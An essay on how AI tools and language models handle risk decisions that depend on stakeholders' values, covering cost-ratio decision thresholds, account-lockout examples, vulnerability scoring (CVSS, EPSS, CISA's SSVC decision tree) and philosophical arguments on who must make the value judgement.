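# AI systems in risk decisions that depend on human values

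## How a risk decision combines estimates and values

A risk decision is a choice between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It depends on an estimate of what may happen and a judgement of how much each outcome matters to the people it would affect. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that respond to questions and instructions in ordinary language, now give confident advice on such decisions, often without being told what those people care about. People disagree about whether this is a serious defect and what to do about it.

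A company uses a tool that monitors sign-ins and must either lock a suspicious account or leave it open. For one employee's account, the tool estimates the likelihood of a takeover at 0.2. The impact is what would follow from the decision. If the tool leaves a compromised account open, an intruder could read mail and redirect payments. If it locks the account on a false alarm, an honest employee cannot work until the help desk restores access. The employee, the company and the customers whose data the account can reach are all stakeholders, the people or organisations that bear the consequences of the decision. Saying that a missed takeover would be ten times as bad as a needless lockout is a value judgement, a judgement of how much an outcome matters rather than how likely it is, and it cannot be determined from sign-in data alone. The company may also have a risk appetite, the amount and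 kind of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. A firm that accepts occasional break-ins so that its staff can work undisturbed has a bigger appetite for this risk than a bank that does not.

Tools of this kind are on the market. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes a service that scores each user on the probability that someone has compromised their account, then passes the score to a policy that the customer has configured. The policy can block the user, force a password change or ask for more proof of identity. Microsoft writes that organisations must decide which level of risk triggers a control, balancing security against the productivity of their users.

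### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that the company can put a number on each kind of mistake. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (locking out the rightful owner) and C_FN the cost of a missed danger (leaving an intruder in), and let p be the probability of a takeover. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set out the standard derivation. Locking goes wrong only if the account was fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the account open goes wrong only if an intruder has it, so the expected cost there is p × C_FN. Locking is the cheaper action when

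(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the decision-maker should act. For an ordinary office worker, a missed takeover might count as 10 units of harm and a needless lockout as 1.

| Action | If an intruder has the account (0.2) | If the account is fine (0.8) | Expected cost |
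|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Leave open | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The estimate of 0.2 is well above it, so the tool should lock the account even though the owner is innocent in four out of five such cases.

Suppose instead that the user is a clinician in mid-shift who needs the account to read charts and order drugs, so a needless lockout also carries a loss of 10. The expected loss from locking the account rises to 8, the expected loss from leaving it open stays at 2, and the threshold is 1/2. The tool should leave the account open. Both decisions are right, even though they use the same estimate and the same arithmetic.

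The costs need not be money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the classic statement of the rule in machine learning, also allows wasted time or the severity of an illness. Multiplying every cost by the same factor leaves the decision unchanged, so all that matters is the cost ratio, which is how many times worse the decision-maker considers a missed danger than a false alarm. At a probability of 0.2, the break-even ratio is 4, so anyone who thinks a missed takeover is more than four times as bad as a needless lockout should lock. At 0.95, nearly everyone would lock, because only a person who thought the lockout at least nineteen times worse than the takeover would hold back. Values therefore affect the decision most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is also why most cases are referred to a person.

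A tool therefore cannot act on a probability without some cost ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which are built to be right as often as possible, in effect act at a threshold of 0.5. This threshold implies a ratio of one, which treats a break-in and a locked-out employee as equally bad. When nobody has stated a ratio, the one implied by a system's choices is its default weighting. An observer who has a system's probabilities and decisions can work out which ratio fits them best. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses this method to study models' advice on whether a patient needs emergency care.

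The costs in this formula are harder to set correctly than they appear. A lockout interrupts the clinician even when there is an intruder. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) accounts for this with a method from 1922, in which acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, ignoring a real danger costs L, and the threshold for acting is C/L. For the office worker, this gives a threshold of 1/10 instead of 1/11, a negligible difference. For the clinician, C and L are both 10, so the threshold is 1 and only certainty would justify a lockout. If the probability of an intruder is 0.2, both methods leave the account open, but at 0.7 they give opposite answers. The formulas agree if C_FP and C_FN measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same circumstances, but a hospital asked "how bad is a lockout?" may be measuring something else.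 Elkan found this kind of mistake in a well-known loan dataset, whose cost table assigned the bank a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the rule to security alerts, weighting a missed attack at 10 and a false alarm at 1, the same weights as in the office worker example. They ran a public benchmark of network traffic through two simple classifiers and compared a cut-off of 0.5 on the original probabilities with a cut-off of 0.0909 on corrected ones. With one of the classifiers, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77 while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. Some of this gain came from weighting the errors, and some came from correcting or compensating for original probabilities that were badly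 off. If the probabilities had been sound, a cut-off of 0.5 would have produced the fewest total errors, but it produced 39,434, against 18,084 for the lower cut-off. The study was a simulation without analysts, and the researchers chose the ten-to-one ratio themselves as "representative". They note that how bad each error is in practice depends on the importance of the machine under attack and on the situation.

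The rule also assumes that the estimate of 0.2 does not change with the stakes. Yamin and colleagues tested this on six small language models (up to 12 billion parameters), using cases from 20 datasets in fields such as finance and medicine. They asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with costs attached. When the models answered directly, their stated probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions to 5–8% for three of the six models. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the largest commercial models are imperfect but fairly coherent. Still, a system that gives both a probability and a recommendation may not have derived one from the other.

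Considering only two actions is also a simplification. Asking for a second proof of identity takes an honest user a few seconds, so the threshold for asking can be very low, which removes much of the conflict between the office worker's case and the clinician's. Some of the conflict remains if the clinician needs a phone to give that proof and the phone is in a locker.

### What the word "risk" already contains

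People who argue about whether a machine can assess risk often mean different things by "risk". *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five common technical senses. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, uses another, defining risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

| Sense of "risk" | In the account case | Value judgement inside it |
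|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may occur | The takeover | That somebody does not want it |
| The cause of such an event | A leaked password | The same |
| The probability of such an event | 0.2 | Only the choice of which event to count |
| Probability multiplied by severity | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | The 10 |
| A decision with known probabilities | Treating the 0.2 as reliable | None to speak of |
| Effect of uncertainty on objectives | What a possible takeover or lockout does to the company's aims | The aims, and their order when they conflict |

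Microsoft's product uses "risk" to mean probability. According to the company's documentation, a "high" risk level means Microsoft is highly confident that someone has compromised the account. The level doesn't measure how much damage the intruder could do, so a trainee and a payroll administrator can have the same one. In professional risk analysis, risk usually means probability multiplied by severity, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces to an influential 1975 study of reactor safety. Under that definition, if both accounts are equally likely to be compromised, the administrator's has the higher risk because an intruder could do more damage with it.

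In that product, the probability is a measurement, but the severity depends partly on values. Kinouchi (2018), in *Philosophical issues related to risks and values*, compares an earthquake in Alaska with an equally probable one in California. The Californian risk is greater because more people and property are exposed, but this assumes that people and property are what should be counted. Counting deaths, the most common measure of severity, also assumes that each life has the same value and that five deaths are five times as bad as one. Most people will accept this, but few would accept a similar scale for lost limbs. Kinouchi observes that Admiral Nelson could command a fleet with one arm but would have struggled on a rolling deck without a leg, while the fighter pilot Douglas Bader flew without legs but could hardly have done so without an arm. The two men would have ranked these losses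 in opposite orders, and neither ranking shows how many times worse one loss is than the other, which the threshold formula requires.

ISO 31000 puts values first because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so there is no risk until someone has objectives. The notes to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces, add that the effect can be positive as well as negative. Under this definition, a tool that has complete data on sign-ins but no information about the hospital's objectives has not assessed the hospital's risk.

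Even the probability estimate may depend partly on values. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger. What people treat as settled depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

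### Four meanings of "cannot know"

Critics of AI advice often object that the system cannot know what the stakeholder cares about. This objection can mean at least four things, which require different remedies.

The ward manager knows that the clinician is in mid-shift, but nobody told the tool, which has no access to the rota. The remedy is to supply that information, and some products allow this. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators exempt named accounts from automatic responses. Another route is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision-tree method for choosing how urgently to fix a software flaw. A system can at least detect that information is missing. Yamin and colleagues gave their models problems in which an irrelevant detail had replaced one or both of the costs. In one, a student seems likely to drop out, and the text gives the cost of failing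 to help but not the cost of helping needlessly. No threshold exists without both costs, so the right answer is to report the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. When they answered directly, the untrained models correctly identified which cost was missing, if any, on only 11–43% of items. After training for the task, five of the six reached at least 93%, so the fault looks fixable, at least when the costs are given as plain numbers.

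The stakeholder has not worked out how many interrupted drug orders are worth one prevented break-in, perhaps because nobody at the hospital has ever asked. Kinouchi calls this evaluative uncertainty and sets it beside the more familiar uncertainty about facts. Some people refuse on principle to trade certain things, such as a life or a species, against money, and for them the ratio may not exist. Asking the stakeholder may help them form an answer, but they have no existing answer to report.

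Stakeholders disagree about the ratio. The security team says ten to one, the ward says one to one, and the patients, whose records an intruder would read, were not at the meeting. Both positions are clear, but at a probability of 0.2 they lead to different actions. Hardly anyone would rather fly with a possibly defective engine than delay the flight, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people disagree about how much evidence should trigger action against a chemical that may be harmful. The formula takes only one ratio, and averaging ten and one is itself a judgement about how much each group's losses should count.

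An AI system may lack the authority to make a risk decision even if it predicts every stakeholder's priorities without error. Whether it may expose patients to a risk they have not accepted would remain an open question. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, asks when it is justified to expose others to a risk and whether their consent justifies it. Better prediction does not answer these questions. Software can act on authority that people in an organisation have delegated to it in advance, as with Microsoft's automatic suspension of accounts that its software classifies as compromised.

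More than one of these concerns can apply to the same decision, and evidence that addresses one may be irrelevant to another. For example, a study showing that a model predicts patients' wishes well is a good answer to the concern that the model lacks information about those wishes, but it doesn't address whether the model should have the authority to decide.

### Four views on what to do

Much of the disagreement over AI in risk decisions is about which of these obstacles is the real one. Some people think an accountable person must make the value judgement, since whoever accepts a risk on behalf of others has to be able to answer for it. Others would have machines estimate what may happen, people set the priorities, and an explicit rule such as the threshold formula combine the two. A more hopeful group thinks systems can learn what people care about well enough to act on it, by watching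 their choices or asking them. Still others think people apply their own values so inconsistently that a machine applying one set of values steadily would be an improvement.

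## What a security risk analyst has to know about the organisation

Each of these views depends on an assumption about how much of a risk decision can come from data and how much has to come from the organisation. Software patching is a good case for testing those assumptions, because security specialists have split patching decisions into small steps and published the rules they use.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a remote-support program, which technicians use to control computers from elsewhere. An attacker who persuades a member of staff to open a link can use the flaw to take full control of the program, and criminals have already begun to exploit it. The maker has released a patch, but installing it takes each computer out of service for several hours. At every organisation that uses the program, an analyst has to decide whether to patch tonight or wait for the regular monthly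 update.

| Step | What the analyst needs to know | What kind of knowledge it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | What it is and which versions have it | Fact about the world |
| Rate its severity | How much control an attacker gains | Fact about the world |
| Judge the threat | Whether attackers use it now or soon will | Fact about the world |
| Locate it | Which computers run the program and who can reach them | Fact about the organisation |
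| Trace what depends on it | Which services would stop, and which of them are essential | Fact about the organisation, then a priority |
| Weigh the harm | How bad a stopped service, a leak or an injury would be | Priority |
| Weigh the fix | How long the computers would be down, and how much that matters | Fact about the organisation, then a priority |
| Choose an action | How much of this risk the organisation will live with | Priority (its risk appetite) |

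Outsiders usually know neither the facts about the organisation nor its priorities, so the two are easy to confuse. A scanner on the hospital's network can find every computer that runs the program, but it can't show how many cancelled appointments the hospital would accept to close the flaw a week earlier.

### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Most flaws that reach an analyst have a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that the score runs from 0 to 10 and that 9.0 or above counts as critical. Version 4 of the system is the newest, but version 3 was still more widely used when they wrote.

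The required part of the score consists of base metrics, which have the same values for every organisation. They cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is and whether a user has to do something, such as opening a link. They also cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems that the attack affects. An organisation can override these values with optional environmental metrics to reflect how important the affected machine is to it. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public reference on flaws, publishes only the base score by default, because the rest depends on the organisation and the date. An analyst who uses only that score has a severity rating that ignores what the machine is for.

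Filling in the environmental metrics would help, but the result would still be a number between 0 and 10. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) complain that the CVSS standard gives no clear advice on how a score should inform a decision, and that its maintainers have never justified the formula. They add that the scores have a stated margin of half a point either way. By their calculation, a flaw scored at 8.9 is 60% "high" and 40% "critical". A company that requires critical flaws to be patched within two days would let this one wait longer because its score is a tenth of a point below the critical threshold.

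The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the figure daily from information such as the vendor, the flaw's age, mentions of it online and whether working attack code is public. This figure resembles the p in the threshold formula, but the probability that attackers will use the flaw against a particular hospital also depends on that hospital's defences. EPSS also does not estimate the damage, so it supplies neither of the costs that the formula needs.

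Koscinski and colleagues checked old EPSS forecasts against a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Fewer than 20% of these flaws had ever scored above 0.5 before they entered the catalogue, which the researchers count as a failure of the forecast. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because an organisation with a cost ratio of ten to one would act at a score of about 0.09, and the 20% figure doesn't show how many flaws had passed that level.

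The same researchers used four systems, including CVSS and EPSS, to score 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. When they sorted the scores into bands, the bands from any two systems matched about as often as they would by chance. Some disagreement is expected, since a severe flaw that nobody exploits should score high for severity and low for likelihood. It becomes a problem when an organisation treats either score as an instruction to patch.

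### How SSVC combines facts and priorities

SSVC, the decision-tree method, came out of this dissatisfaction. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created it in 2019 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency. It outputs an action instead of a score. Spring and colleagues, who wrote the second version, argue that numbers are useful when good data exist and the stakeholders agree on how to measure, and that neither condition holds for software flaws. They presented their decision trees as hypotheses that still needed testing.

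An analyst using SSVC answers a handful of questions, called decision points, and each has a short list of permitted answers. Every possible combination of answers is a row in a table, and each row has an outcome. Because a company that writes software faces different choices from one that installs it, the method has several trees. In the one for organisations that install patches, which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains, the outcomes run from "defer" to "immediate", and "immediate" can mean pausing normal operations. (CERT/CC is the institute's centre for coordinating the response to software flaws.)

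CISA (2022) published its own decision tree for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and invited others to use it. The tree has four decision points.

| Decision point | What the analyst establishes | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers use the flaw, or a public method for doing so exists | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can automate every step from finding targets to breaking in | No, yes |
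| Technical impact | How much control of the vulnerable component an attacker gains | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How far essential work and people's welfare depend on the component | Low, medium, high |

Each of the 36 possible combinations of these answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means that the flaw needs no action now and the organisation can fix it at its normal update. "Track*" has the same timetable but requires closer monitoring. "Attend" means that supervisors should be involved and the flaw should be fixed sooner than normal. "Act" means that the organisation's leaders should be involved and the flaw should be fixed as soon as possible.

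CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* separates two kinds of decision point. Stakeholder-agnostic points, which include exploitation, automatability and technical impact, describe the world outside the organisation, and nearly everyone should give the same answer to them. Answers to stakeholder-specific points, which include the mission and well-being point, depend on the organisation. CERT/CC's own example is system exposure, or how easily an attacker can reach the system from the internet. Exposure differs between organisations but is a matter of fact, so a stakeholder-specific point does not necessarily depend on values.

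CISA's mission and well-being rating combines two others. The analyst rates the component's part in essential work as minimal, support or essential, and the harm to people if someone compromises it as minimal, material or irreversible. The combined rating is high if the component is essential or the harm is irreversible, low if both ratings are minimal, and medium otherwise.

Those definitions involve a good deal of moral judgement. Harm is material if it includes an injury to users, the likely bankruptcy of several people or distress so widespread that people need counselling. It is irreversible if several deaths are likely or if a system such as elections could collapse, but no amount of psychological harm counts as irreversible. A flaw in one agency's essential function that would hurt nobody gets the same rating as a flaw that would probably kill several people. CISA may have good reasons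 for this, given whom it serves, but a hospital could reasonably want a different scale.

The outcome column reflects an organisation's risk appetite. CERT/CC explains that two teams can choose different outcomes for the same row and both be right, provided each writes down its choice and applies it consistently. A well-staffed organisation, for example, might defer fewer cases than the standard tree recommends. CERT/CC advises teams to change the outcomes rather than the definitions of the decision points, so that people who disagree can find the exact row on which they differ.

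The earlier example of the suspicious sign-in needed a cost ratio of ten to one. SSVC has no such number because its answers are ranked without numerical values. "Active" exploitation is worse than a public proof of concept, but SSVC doesn't define how much worse. The outcome assigned to a row takes the place of the cost ratio, since choosing "Act" over "Attend" means judging that the danger justifies the extra disruption. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* accordingly describes the method as a way for analysts to follow priorities they have agreed with their leadership. An organisation that adopts CISA's tree unchanged also adopts CISA's risk appetite. This is a default weighting, but it is unusually visible because anybody can read the 36 rows and object to one of them.

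### One flaw in three organisations

The flaw in the remote-support program is under active exploitation, and its technical impact is total. It is not automatable, because each attack requires somebody to open a link. These three answers are the same for every organisation and lead to rows 28 to 30 of CISA's tree.

| Organisation | Where the program runs | Mission and well-being | Row | Outcome |
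|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design studio | Spare laptops | Low | 28 | Track |
| School | Computers that control workshop machines | Medium | 29 | Attend |
| Hospital | Computers that control infusion pumps | High | 30 | Act |

The studio could lose the laptops without stopping work or hurting anyone. At the school, an intruder could injure a pupil, which is material harm, although lessons would continue without the workshop. At the hospital, someone who tampered with the pumps could kill several patients. The base CVSS score and the EPSS forecast would be the same in all three places, but the right response ranges from waiting for the next update to calling the chief executive in the middle of the night.

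Most of the difference between the studio and the hospital is factual. Anyone who learned that the program ran on infusion pumps would answer "high", and so could a tool with an accurate inventory. But suppose a group of hospitals uses the program only on the computers that book appointments, where a break-in would injure nobody. CISA defines an essential function as one that the organisation must keep going during a disruption. Managers who agree on every fact about the computers could still disagree about whether booking meets that test. Those who think it does would answer "high" and get "Act", while those who think it only supports the essential work of treating patients would answer "medium" and get "Attend".

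The example is typical. Changing mission and well-being from low to high changes the outcome in 11 of the 12 possible combinations of the three agnostic decision points. The exception is a flaw that has no known exploitation, is not automatable and gives partial control, which is always "Track". In nine of the 11, the change also affects how soon CISA recommends the fix. If mission and well-being is low, the outcome is never higher than "Attend", whatever the flaw.

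Real flaws show the same sensitivity. Koscinski and colleagues had an experienced security team apply CISA's tree to their 600 Microsoft flaws. The team considered mission and well-being specific to each organisation, so it worked out the outcomes for all three answers rather than picking one. Fewer than a tenth of the flaws landed in the three categories above "Track" with "medium", compared with more than half with "high". An organisation's answer can therefore determine whether its staff face a few dozen pressing flaws or several hundred.

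CISA's Vulnrichment project, announced in May 2024, adds SSVC answers for exploitation, automatability and technical impact to the public CVE records it analyses, but leaves out mission and well-being. The analyst who downloads the record for the remote-support flaw would find "active", "no" and "total", and would still have to choose between "Track", "Attend" and "Act". CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* promotes the data as making it much easier to decide what to patch first. That is fair, since it saves each organisation from researching the same facts, but on CISA's own tree those facts alone determine the outcome in only one of 12 combinations.

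CISA's decision tree does not allow "unknown" as an answer. Where evidence is lacking, CISA chooses the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and it warns that this requires reliable historical evidence. Such evidence often exists for exploitation. But an analyst or a program that applies the same approach to mission and well-being, without asking anyone at the organisation, is guessing at what the organisation does and values.

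### Priorities that seldom appear in a scan or a ticket

A vulnerability scan lists machines, software versions and flaws. The ticket that follows typically adds a severity score, a deadline and the name of whoever must do the work. Both usually omit several things that should affect the decision.

An analyst has to know how much downtime the organisation can tolerate. CISA tells analysts to record how hard a fix is to apply, and rates the difficulty as high if the fix needs exceptional downtime or would leave the system working below an acceptable level. But this rating does not change the outcome of CISA's decision tree. In terms of the threshold formula, the tree includes the harm a missed danger would do to each organisation but leaves out the harm done by acting. The hospital with the infusion pumps gets "Act" whether patching means restarting one spare pump or emptying a ward. CISA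 presumably expects people to deal with this when they meet to plan the response, since "Act" calls for such a meeting. A program that applied patches automatically based on the tree's outcome would skip that meeting.

CERT/CC suggests that organisations add their own decision points for such concerns. Its example is a financial institution that has very little tolerance for changes to the system that clears its transactions, and for which a faulty patch might be worse than the flaw it was meant to fix.

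An analyst also has to know the organisation's duties to particular people, which CISA's definition of well-being does not reliably cover. A leak of psychiatric records that devastated six patients would fall short of the "widespread" psychological harm the definition requires, even though the hospital promised each of them confidentiality. CERT/CC proposes that a group of healthcare organisations could add a decision point for whether a flaw affects the privacy of patients' data. Duties can also rule out a fix, since CISA notes that regulation may prevent an organisation from applying one.

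Neither of CISA's two definitions includes reputation. A charity that depends on donors' trust might treat a small, embarrassing breach as a threat to its existence, while a company whose customers cannot easily leave might consider it minor. Contracts, a pending merger or a promise the chief executive made after the last breach can matter as much as reputation, and the analyst may learn of them only by talking to colleagues. If the organisation decides to leave a flaw unpatched, somebody needs the authority to accept the risk, and the ticket may not name that person.

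### Where AI tools come in

AI's most visible effect so far has been on the number of flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026 and was on course for 96,000 by the end of the year, and that AI-assisted research was driving the increase. No organisation can examine each of these by hand, so there is strong pressure to automate the sorting.

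The public databases are under the same pressure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 and still fell behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that in April NIST began to concentrate on flaws that CISA lists as already exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity scores. NIST chose these groups because they could have widespread impact, which is sensible for a national agency. But a clinic that depends on an obscure scheduling program has other priorities. Flaws in that program may stay in the category "Not Scheduled" unless the clinic emails NIST to ask for help, and any AI tool that relies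 on the database would then lack NIST's details about them.

NIST hopes that better automated tools will let it handle the volume. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research. The US government has also promised an AI-powered clearinghouse for flaws, called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had oversold it, although it could help organisations prioritise their patching. A national service is well placed to establish the facts that are the same for everyone. But to rank flaws for a particular hospital, it would need the hospital to describe its systems and priorities, and many organisations would hesitate to hand over a list of their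 weakest points.

Analysts already use products every day that rank flaws with machine learning, such as EPSS. Koscinski and colleagues also tested the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's reading of the flaw's public description with a record of how often attackers have exploited the same product. Neither uses any information about the organisation that will act on the ranking. A forecast of what attackers will do doesn't need that information, but anyone who patches in the order of the forecast will treat the studio's laptops and the hospital's pumps alike.

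It might be possible to fill in some of the missing context automatically. CERT/CC's *SSVC using Current Information Sources* considers attaching a safety rating to each product in a standard list of software. CERT/CC thinks this might work for rating the harm that a product's usual use could cause, but that a standard list is too broad to capture safety in a specific setting. The remote-support program, for example, is usually used on office computers, so a general rating would probably put it at the low end. That would be right for the studio but would dangerously understate the possible harm at the hospital.

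Language models can take in much more context than a product list can hold, including policies, contracts and an analyst's description of the ward, and can explain a recommendation in ordinary words. Spring and colleagues ruled out most machine learning in 2021 partly because a competent non-expert could not follow how it reached a result. A fluent explanation only partly meets that objection because, as reported earlier, small models often recommend actions that contradict their own stated probabilities. A later section describes direct tests of language models on SSVC decisions. In everyday use, much depends on what the analyst supplies. If an analyst pastes in the public record of the remote-support flaw and asks whether the patch can wait, the model has the three answers that CISA publishes but not whether the program runs on a spare laptop or an infusion pump.

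## The view that an accountable person must make the value judgement

Suppose the hospital's analyst gives the model everything it lacked: where the remote-support program runs, which wards depend on the pumps, how long patching would take and what the hospital has promised its patients. The model recommends waiting until Sunday night, when the wards are quiet, and its reasoning looks sound. Some people think the hospital still has not made a decision. Waiting leaves patients in some danger for several days, and they believe a named person must judge that danger tolerable and answer for the judgement.

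People who hold this view tend to treat three arguments as one, though they support different conclusions. The first is that every risk decision involves a value judgement, so handing the decision to a tool only hides the judgement. The second is that imposing a risk on other people takes authority, which a tool does not have. The third is that only people can answer for what happens. The first argument does not by itself require a person to make the judgement.

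### Rudner's argument that values are unavoidable

The classic version of the unavoidability argument comes from the philosophy of science. Many philosophers in the 1950s accepted that values influence which questions scientists study, but thought that values had no proper place in how scientists answer them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, disagreed. His argument runs as follows:

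1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand much stronger evidence about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever consciously asked themselves this question.

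A security analyst who examines a computer and reports no sign of an intruder has likewise accepted a hypothesis. An hour's search might be enough for one of the design studio's spare laptops but not for a computer that controls infusion pumps.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, show the trade-off with a medical test that gives each patient a score. Healthy people score 0 on average and ill people 2, but the scores overlap, so every cut-off misclassifies somebody. If a scanner for infected computers had the same pattern of scores, its maker would face these options:

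| Cut-off | Infected computers missed, per 100 infected | Clean computers flagged, per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 69 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 1 |

The maker has to ship the scanner with some cut-off, and the scores alone do not show which one is best. Kaivanto and Steel add that the choice depends on how common the problem is as well as how serious each error is. If one computer in 100 is infected, a cut-off of 1 flags about 19 clean computers for every infected one it catches. The threshold formula accounts for this, since the probability p reflects how common infections are, but a cut-off on a raw score does not.

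One objection is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to accept or reject it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this position famous three years after Rudner's paper. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, which also requires a value judgement.

### The reliabilist reply

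Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject step 4. They agree that evidence never proves a hypothesis and that scientists need a threshold, but deny that ethics has to set it. In their account, scientists try to find as many real effects and accept as few false ones as possible, and the best threshold depends on things like sample sizes and how many of a field's hypotheses turn out to be true. That is why particle physicists demand far stronger evidence than psychologists. Social scientists also apply the same 5% standard to feminist and conservative hypotheses, which would be strange if they were basing it on their social values.

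No threshold for tolerable false alarms is exact, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that social values cannot make it exact. Suppose researchers are testing whether a drug causes breast cancer, and they raise the tolerated rate of false alarms from 5% to 9% because they think missing a real danger to women would be worse. Their feminist values do not explain why a result at 8.99% should count and one at 9.01% should not. Letting values move the threshold also risks wishful thinking. Loose enough testing can produce "evidence" that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger, so something has to limit how far the threshold may move. If that limit comes from concern for truth, then the threshold ultimately depends on concern for truth rather than on social values.

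Their revised paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), bases this on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable but fallible procedure produced it. On this view, a threshold is part of a procedure that a community of scientists uses and corrects over many years, and it needs no separate defence in each case.

This is a good reply for published research, where a shared standard lets scientists compare and combine results. For patching, a shared standard would give the studio and the hospital the same answer, which is the problem SSVC was meant to solve. The long run is also less help to a hospital, which may make only a few decisions about its pumps and may never learn which were mistakes.

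More importantly, the reply has little bearing on risk decisions. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish between asking what the evidence supports and asking whether it is good enough to act on for a particular purpose, and they leave social stakes to whoever acts. Engineers use Newton's mechanics knowing it is strictly false, and a government may reasonably act on weak evidence if waiting could do harm. Locking an account and leaving a pump unpatched are both actions, so even if the reply succeeds completely, someone or something still has to weigh the consequences. The reply does help the makers of forecasts such as EPSS, who can aim for accuracy and leave the weighing to others.

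The difficult cases fall between reporting evidence and acting on it. A tool that labels an account "high risk" only describes it, but its designers had to decide where "high" begins, knowing that customers would lock accounts based on the label. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An AI tool that advises a hospital is much more like a policy adviser than a particle physicist. Uygun Tunç and Tunç could answer that an honest report states its uncertainty and that reporting is different from acting. That is a fair defence of a tool that gives a probability, but not of one that only outputs "clean".

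However, Rudner's argument does not require a human being to set the standard. The scanner's cut-off reflects a value judgement even if an engineer chose it for convenience ten years ago. Rudner objected to people making such judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and a company could meet that objection by carefully working out how much worse one kind of error is than the other and writing that ratio into the software. Anyone who thinks a person must decide each time, or at all, needs another argument.

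### The argument from authority

Suppose a model could predict the hospital chief executive's decisions perfectly, and it left the pumps unpatched until Sunday because it forecast that she would. The patients would be in exactly as much danger as if she had decided herself. Supporters of the argument from authority think the model's decision would still be defective, because she did not make it. They see the same defect in a city cancelling its mayoral election because a polling company with a perfect record has already named the winner. The right candidate would take office, but without anybody having elected her.

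The chief executive is entitled to make the decision because of her position. A board appointed her and can overrule or dismiss her, she has legal duties, and patients can complain about her to a regulator. None of this applies to the model, however well it predicts her decisions.

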